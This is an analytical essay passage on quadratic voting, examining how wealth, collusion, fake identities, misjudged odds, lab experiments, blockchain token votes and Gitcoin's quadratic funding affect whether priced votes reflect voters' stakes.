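The squared price limits a group's influence even less than one person's. If one person spent the whole $2.6 billion from those 100 families, she would get about 51,000 votes. If each family spent an equal share, $26 million, it would get about 5,100 votes, or 510,000 for the group. If 155 million other Americans each bought a hundredth of a vote, 1.55 million in total, the hundred families would hold a quarter of all the votes, compared with about 3% for the single buyer. In practice the families support different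 candidates, so some of their votes would cancel out.

A very rich person could also stop buying votes once advertising became the less expensive way to gain an advantage. Berlusconi's last vote costs about €100,000. Suppose that he could win over an opponent with €100 of advertising, and that everyone else buys a hundredth of a vote. Each convert moves a hundredth of a vote from the other side to his, which changes the margin by a fiftieth of a vote. Fifty converts are therefore worth one purchased vote, and they cost €5,000. He would stop buying votes when the next one cost more than that. By then he would have bought 2,500 votes for €6.25 million, leaving nearly all of his €2.5 billion for advertising.

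Posner and Weyl expect advertising to matter less under quadratic voting. Campaigns now aim at swing voters, who don't care much and so are easy to persuade. Under quadratic voting, these people would buy few votes even if they changed their minds, so campaigns would aim at people with strong feelings, who may listen more carefully to arguments. This is possible, but campaigns might find it easier to alarm people who already agree with them, which would also gain votes, since someone who comes to feel twice as strongly about an issue buys twice as many.

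### Formal and informal influence

Laurence and Sher accept that rich people have too much influence now, but they want evidence that quadratic voting would reduce it. Even if it did, they think inequality in the voting rule itself is worse than similar inequality from donations and lobbying, because a rule that openly gives the rich more votes sends a stronger signal that society doesn't care whether everyone has an equal say. So they think selling votes would be worthwhile only if it greatly reduced informal influence, and they doubt it would.

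This is a good reply for anyone who accepts their legitimacy requirement. It matters less to someone who cares only about welfare, since a patient who can't afford a medicine is just as badly off whether the drug company used lobbyists or votes. Posner and Weyl could add that priced votes would make the influence of money easier to see and would send the money to other voters instead of advertising companies.

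But this defence works only if rich people buy votes instead of lobbying, and they would have good reason to do both. Lobbyists influence which proposals reach a vote and what those proposals contain. The drug companies got what they wanted by keeping cheaper imports out of the bill, and a different way of voting on the finished bill wouldn't have added them. Priced votes would probably reduce some campaign spending, because a person's first few votes are cheap. For the very rich, though, priced votes look more like an addition to existing forms of influence than a replacement.

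A country could limit donations and lobbying when it introduced priced votes. Such limits are difficult to pass in the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down several. But a country could also adopt these limits and keep equal votes, so the fairest comparison is between the two voting rules with the same limits in place.

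## Does priced voting work with real voters and real money?

Quadratic voting picks the side with the larger total willingness to pay only if voters act alone, care only about the decision and their money, and agree on p, the chance that one more vote changes the result. Real voters may not fit any of these theoretical assumptions.

### Proxies and agreements

The rising price of each extra vote gives people a reason to buy votes through others. Ten votes cost one person $100, but they cost her only $10 if she gives ten friends $1 each and each buys one vote. In general, V votes spread evenly over M people cost V²/M. Goeree and Zhang (2016) point out in *One Man, One Bid* that the money one person would spend on 100 votes buys 1,000 if a hundred people share the purchase.

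A secret ballot makes it harder to check that a proxy has done as she promised. The online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* quotes an article by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who thinks ordinary secrecy isn't enough and wants voters to be unable to prove how they voted. He says the system collapses into one dollar, one vote if people can sell their votes.

Under quadratic voting, people who already agree with each other can gain by colluding, without any bribes. Suppose a proposal would cost 200 people $1 each, while one supporter would gain $100 and three others $1 each. Everyone puts p at 1 in 25. If they all act alone, the opponents buy 4 votes and the supporters buy 2.06, so the proposal fails, as it should. But if the four supporters act as a team, each buys votes as though she would gain the whole $103 herself. They buy 2.06 votes each, or 8.24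 together, at a total cost of about $17, and the proposal passes. Under one person, one vote, the four would gain nothing by teaming up, since they would vote the same way anyway. For this reason, the blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* treats collusion as a bigger problem for quadratic voting than for ordinary voting.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated that a conspiracy of three to seven people could do real damage in an electorate the size of California's if nobody suspected them. He used approximations instead of full proofs, and assumed that the conspirators were the people with the most extreme views.

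He expects two things to limit such groups. Each member can save money by secretly buying fewer votes than she promised. When the two sides are evenly matched, this temptation should be enough to break up the group. When they aren't, it raises the number of conspirators needed to nearly 100. Other voters may also buy more votes if they know that a conspiracy is possible. In his example based on Proposition 8, a group of the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would then raise inefficiency from 0.058% to only about 0.5%. (On this scale a coin toss scores 50%, so an inefficiency of 5% means losing a tenth of the possible gain over a coin toss.)

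The first of these limits holds only if conspirators are selfish. Kaplow and Kominers (2016) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that members of a group may buy extra votes out of loyalty. For example, a churchgoer who buys five votes because her congregation expects it isn't looking for a chance to cheat the group.

Voting under fake identities works like recruiting proxies, but without the risk that a proxy breaks the agreement. Weyl estimates that one extreme voter in California would need to pose as one or two dozen people to make a significant difference. If others anticipated the fraud, she would need hundreds of thousands of identities.

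### Guessing the odds

To work out how many votes to buy, a voter has to estimate p, the chance that one more vote would change the outcome. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that most people could estimate it to within a factor of ten. In their example, p is one in a million and a voter would gain $10,000 if her side won. She should buy 0.005 votes, which would cost her 0.0025 cents. Someone with ten times as much at stake should spend 0.25 cents.

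Voters who have made the trip to the polling station may just spend $1 on one vote. If everyone does this, the result is the same as under a headcount. Even a minority of such voters could far outvote the rest. If 250,000 out of a million voters spend $1 each, they cast 250,000 votes. Kaplow and Kominers estimate that the other 750,000, buying the theoretically correct number of votes with $10,000 each at stake, would cast about 30,000 between them.

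Some people would presumably spend more when they cared more, but perhaps not by enough. Someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbour might spend $100 where he spends $10, which gets her only 3.2 times as many votes because votes rise with the square root of spending. Spending in proportion like this would also reduce the effect of wealth. If the surgeon spends ten times as much as the teacher because she is ten times as rich, she gets 3.2 times as many votes, instead of the ten times that the theory predicts.

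Paying may also change who votes. The expected net gain from buying votes rises with the square of a person's stake. If people voted only when this gain exceeded the trouble of voting, turnout could rise with the square of the stake too. Since voters also buy votes in proportion to their stakes, someone with twice the stake would then cast eight times as many votes on average. Kaplow and Kominers don't expect this in practice, because most people vote for social or moral reasons. They worry more that having to pay, and to do something like a maths test, would weaken those reasons.

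Misjudged odds do surprisingly little harm if the errors are unrelated to what people want. Suppose each voter's estimate is the true p multiplied by a personal error. When the two sides are evenly balanced, Weyl's result for a large electorate amounts to the same formula as for differences in the marginal utility of money. Quadratic voting achieves 1 / √(1 + CV²) of the possible gain, where CV now describes the errors. If half the voters think p is ten times as high as the other half do, CV is 0.82 and quadratic voting achieves 77% of the possible gain, nearly as much as a headcount does when stakes follow a normal distribution.

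Weyl writes that with normally distributed stakes, a headcount does better than quadratic voting once the standard deviation of the errors exceeds 57% of their mean. By his formula, 57% is the variance and the standard deviation is 76%, so quadratic voting is a little more robust than he claims. A few wild overestimates do more harm. If 1% of voters put p a hundred times higher than everyone else, they cast about half the votes, and the share falls to 20%.

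When one side clearly has more at stake, unrelated errors can help. People who overestimate p buy more votes than they should, which makes it harder for a single extremist to outbid them all.

### When one side overestimates more than the other

Errors that differ between the two sides don't cancel out. The economists John Goodman and Philip Porter imagine that supporters of a public project put the chance that one more vote will change the outcome at one in a million on average, while opponents put it at two in a million. The opponents then buy twice as many votes for each dollar they have at stake, and they defeat any project that isn't worth at least twice its cost.

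Goodman and Porter also estimate the waste when a government is deciding how much to spend. They assume that people want 1% more of a public good when its price falls by 1%. If opponents overestimate p by a factor of r relative to supporters, the government provides only 1/r of the ideal amount. For r = 2, they put the loss at 50 cents for every dollar the government does spend. This treats a curve as a straight line. Under their assumptions the exact loss per dollar is

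r × ln(r) − (r − 1)

which is 39 cents for a factor of two and $1.30 for a factor of three. These are still very large losses from what looks like a small disagreement about a tiny probability.

Weyl examines one reason why the two sides might disagree about how close a vote will be. When nobody knows how popular a proposal is, voters treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. People who oppose the favourite therefore expect a closer result than its supporters do, and buy more votes for a given stake. This bias is self-limiting, because if it made the underdog likely to win, the underdog would become the favourite. The inefficiency of quadratic voting never exceeded 5% in his examples. In the one based on Proposition 8, it was 4%, compared with 47% for a headcount. In an example where stakes were symmetric around their average, the headcount was fully efficient, while quadratic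 voting had an inefficiency of up to 2.2%.

The main disagreement is about where voters' beliefs come from. In Weyl's models, people either reason correctly from what they know or make mistakes unrelated to their stakes. He accepts that mistakes related to voters' stakes would probably do lasting harm, even in very large electorates, but doesn't consider them very realistic. Goodman and Porter expect people to rely on unions, trade associations and other organised groups, which have a strong incentive to tell their members that the vote is close. They also think these groups make collusion easier.

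Goodman and Porter's assumption seems closer to how a heated referendum works, since one side often has more money and better organisation. But on a yes-or-no question, a twofold difference in beliefs changes the result only when the totals are within a factor of two of each other. To win the park vote, the opponents would have to overestimate p by a factor of 45 relative to the supporters.

### Cash and self-expression

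A shortage of cash matters mainly in small groups, where people want more votes. Suppose the residents of a block of flats vote on a change that would cost two of them $2,000 each, and p is 2%. Each of the two would like to buy 20 votes for $400. If one has only $100, she can buy at most ten votes, so her stake counts half as much as her neighbour's. Her share of the refund doesn't help, because it arrives after the vote.

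Some people may also buy votes for the satisfaction of supporting a cause. A voter who gets $4 worth of satisfaction from each vote will buy two, even if he is certain that they won't affect the result. That is 400 times as many as the voter with $10,000 at stake should buy when p is one in a million. As an electorate grows, p shrinks and satisfaction becomes the main reason to buy votes. Weyl finds that quadratic voting still works fairly well if the satisfaction is proportional to a person's stake, apart from random differences between people. The formula for misjudged odds then applies. If satisfaction depends instead on how much people enjoy politics, the vote totals will mostly measure that enjoyment.

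### Experiments with paid votes

Goeree and Zhang tested quadratic prices on 250 students in Zürich. They put participants in groups of three or eleven and assigned each person at random to one of two options. In every round, each participant had a 75% chance of a 10-point stake and a 25% chance of a 70-point stake. Participants gained their stake if their option won and lost it otherwise. For 20 rounds, the groups decided both by majority vote and by buying votes, where each participant received a refund equal to the average of what the others paid. The groups then chose one method for another 20 rounds.

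The money was real but modest. In groups of eleven, 15 points were worth one Swiss franc, so the larger stake was about 4.70 francs. Participants took home 43.40 francs on average, including 15 for showing up.

The table gives results for the groups that chose to keep buying votes. The headcount figures are predictions for the same stakes, but they should be accurate because almost nobody in the experiment voted against their own side.

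| | Headcount's share of the possible gain | Share when people bought votes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 79% | 93% |
| Groups of eleven, cheaper votes | 71% | 85% |
| Groups of eleven, dearer votes | 71% | 89% |

In theory, buying votes should have achieved essentially all of the possible gain. It fell short mainly because people with small stakes bought too many votes. In groups of three, for example, those with large stakes should have bought five times as many votes as the others, but they bought only 2.7 times as many. Goeree and Zhang explained most of the behaviour by assuming that people overestimated their chance of changing the result and made some random errors.

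Eighteen of the twenty larger groups chose to keep buying votes, compared with four of the ten smaller ones. In the larger groups, people with small stakes gained from the system, partly because of the refunds. People with large stakes did no better than they would have under a headcount, and did worse when votes cost more. This counts somewhat against the method, which is supposed to help people who care intensely.

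Liang (2021), in *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, looked for a situation where quadratic voting should fail. Groups of three online participants, two taxpayers and an official, decided whether to pay for an audit, which cost each person 2 points. Only the official knew whether there was anything to steal. If there was and no audit took place, the official gained 6 points and each taxpayer lost 8 (16 cents). The official therefore had the strongest reason to buy votes against an audit exactly when the group needed one.

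The theory predicted that groups would lose about 7.3 points a round under quadratic voting and 6 under a headcount. They actually lost 6.2 and 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials with an opportunity to steal opposed audits less than predicted, and in 10 of 101 cases they voted for one. The same three people played together throughout and saw the vote totals, so some officials may have been trying to earn goodwill. Only 27 people finished the study. Six of the nine groups chose the headcount for the later rounds.

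Both experiments are fairly good evidence that people can use quadratic prices in small groups. They don't show how much influence the rich would gain, because everyone in a group had the same opportunity to buy votes and the experimenters didn't make some participants richer than others. In both experiments, p was also far larger than it would be in a national election. The experimenters assigned people to sides, so no campaign could persuade one side that the vote was closer than the other side thought.

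### Votes attached to tokens

Blockchain organisations vote on much larger sums. Many issue digital tokens and let holders vote on software changes or on spending from a shared fund, usually with one vote per token, much as companies do with shares.

A few token holders usually have most of the votes. The analytics firm Chainalysis examined ten large organisations in 2022 and reported that in several of them, less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer studied three organisations the same year and also found that voting power was highly concentrated, but they rarely saw the largest voters overturn what the smaller ones wanted.

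Low turnout makes it easier for a few holders to win. In July 2024, token holders at Compound, a lending service, approved the transfer of 499,000 tokens, then worth about $24 million, to a scheme backed by a group of large holders. The vote was roughly 682,000 to 634,000. Holders voted only about 13% of Compound's ten million tokens, so 7% were enough to win. The group gave up the transfer soon afterwards as part of a settlement.

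People can also borrow or rent votes. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes in the Beanstalk project, and approved a proposal that emptied its funds. The project lost about $182 million. In April 2025, a buyer paid 5 ether, then less than $10,000, to use the votes of about 19 million Arbitrum tokens, worth about $6.5 million, in a committee election. The low price fits the prediction by Dekel and colleagues that people will sell their votes for almost nothing when a single vote hardly ever changes the result.

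Token holders differ from citizens. Like shareholders, they mostly want the price to rise and can sell quickly if they dislike a decision. Nobody is entitled to a token, so people without one can't complain about lacking a vote. Many holders are anonymous and can split their tokens among any number of accounts, which rules out both a headcount and quadratic prices unless the organisation checks identities. Low turnout among investors is therefore weak evidence about turnout among citizens. The rented votes are more relevant because they show what can happen when people get votes without sharing in the consequences.

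### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a related system for paying for public goods in 2018. Under quadratic funding, people donate to the projects they like and a sponsor adds a matching grant. If person i gives c_i dollars, the project receives

(sum of √c_i)²

A project receives the square of the sum of its donations' square roots, and the matching fund pays whatever the donations don't cover. One donor who gives $100 therefore attracts no matching money, while a hundred donors who give $1 each attract $9,900, bringing the project's total to $10,000. With an unlimited matching fund and donors who act independently, a project's funding should rise until it meets the efficiency criterion, where another dollar is worth exactly a dollar to everyone combined.

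Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019. Its sponsors provide a fixed sum for each round, so Gitcoin scales down the matching grants to fit. A project that cheats therefore leaves less money for the others.

The formula rewards fake identities even more than quadratic voting does. A person who splits $100 among a hundred invented donors raises the match from zero to $9,900, before any scaling. If the money goes to her own project, she also gets the $100 back. Real donors can coordinate to do the same, for example if the project's owner gives each of them the dollar to donate. Some people also made tiny donations from many accounts, hoping that projects would later give their supporters free tokens.

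Gitcoin responded by asking donors for evidence that they were real and distinct people, such as established accounts on other services. It also changed the matching formula. The match is the sum of 2√(c_i × c_j) over every pair of donors, where c_i and c_j are their contributions, so Gitcoin can reduce the amount for pairs who keep supporting the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable, but it also penalises honest donors with shared interests, such as villagers who all donate to their school and clinic, because their donations can resemble collusion.

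### Which failures come from unequal wealth?

Most of these problems would exist even if everyone had equal wealth. Friends with identical savings could still split vote purchases among themselves, invent extra voters, misjudge the odds or spend $1 out of habit. On Gitcoin, a hundred fake donors would attract the same matching funds whether the person who invented them was rich or poor.

Even when everyone behaves as the theory requires, unequal wealth makes quadratic voting follow willingness to pay instead of welfare. It also makes some of the other problems worse. A shortage of cash mainly affects the poor. Rich people can pay more proxies, and poor people have more reason to become proxies. With tokens, unequal ownership gives a few people most of the votes even without cheating.

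If the two sides are evenly balanced, and wealth, stakes and errors are unrelated to one another, the share of the possible gain achieved with both unequal wealth and misjudged odds is the product of the shares achieved with each problem alone. In the town where a fifth of the residents were five times as rich as the rest, quadratic voting achieved 75% of the possible gain with logarithmic welfare. If half the voters also think p is ten times as high as the other half do, this falls to 75% × 77%, or about 58%. Wealth-adjusted pricing would raise it to 77%, slightly below the 80% a headcount achieves when stakes are normally distributed. If one person in a hundred cares a hundred times as much as the others, a headcount achieves only 20%, and quadratic voting does much better even with both problems.
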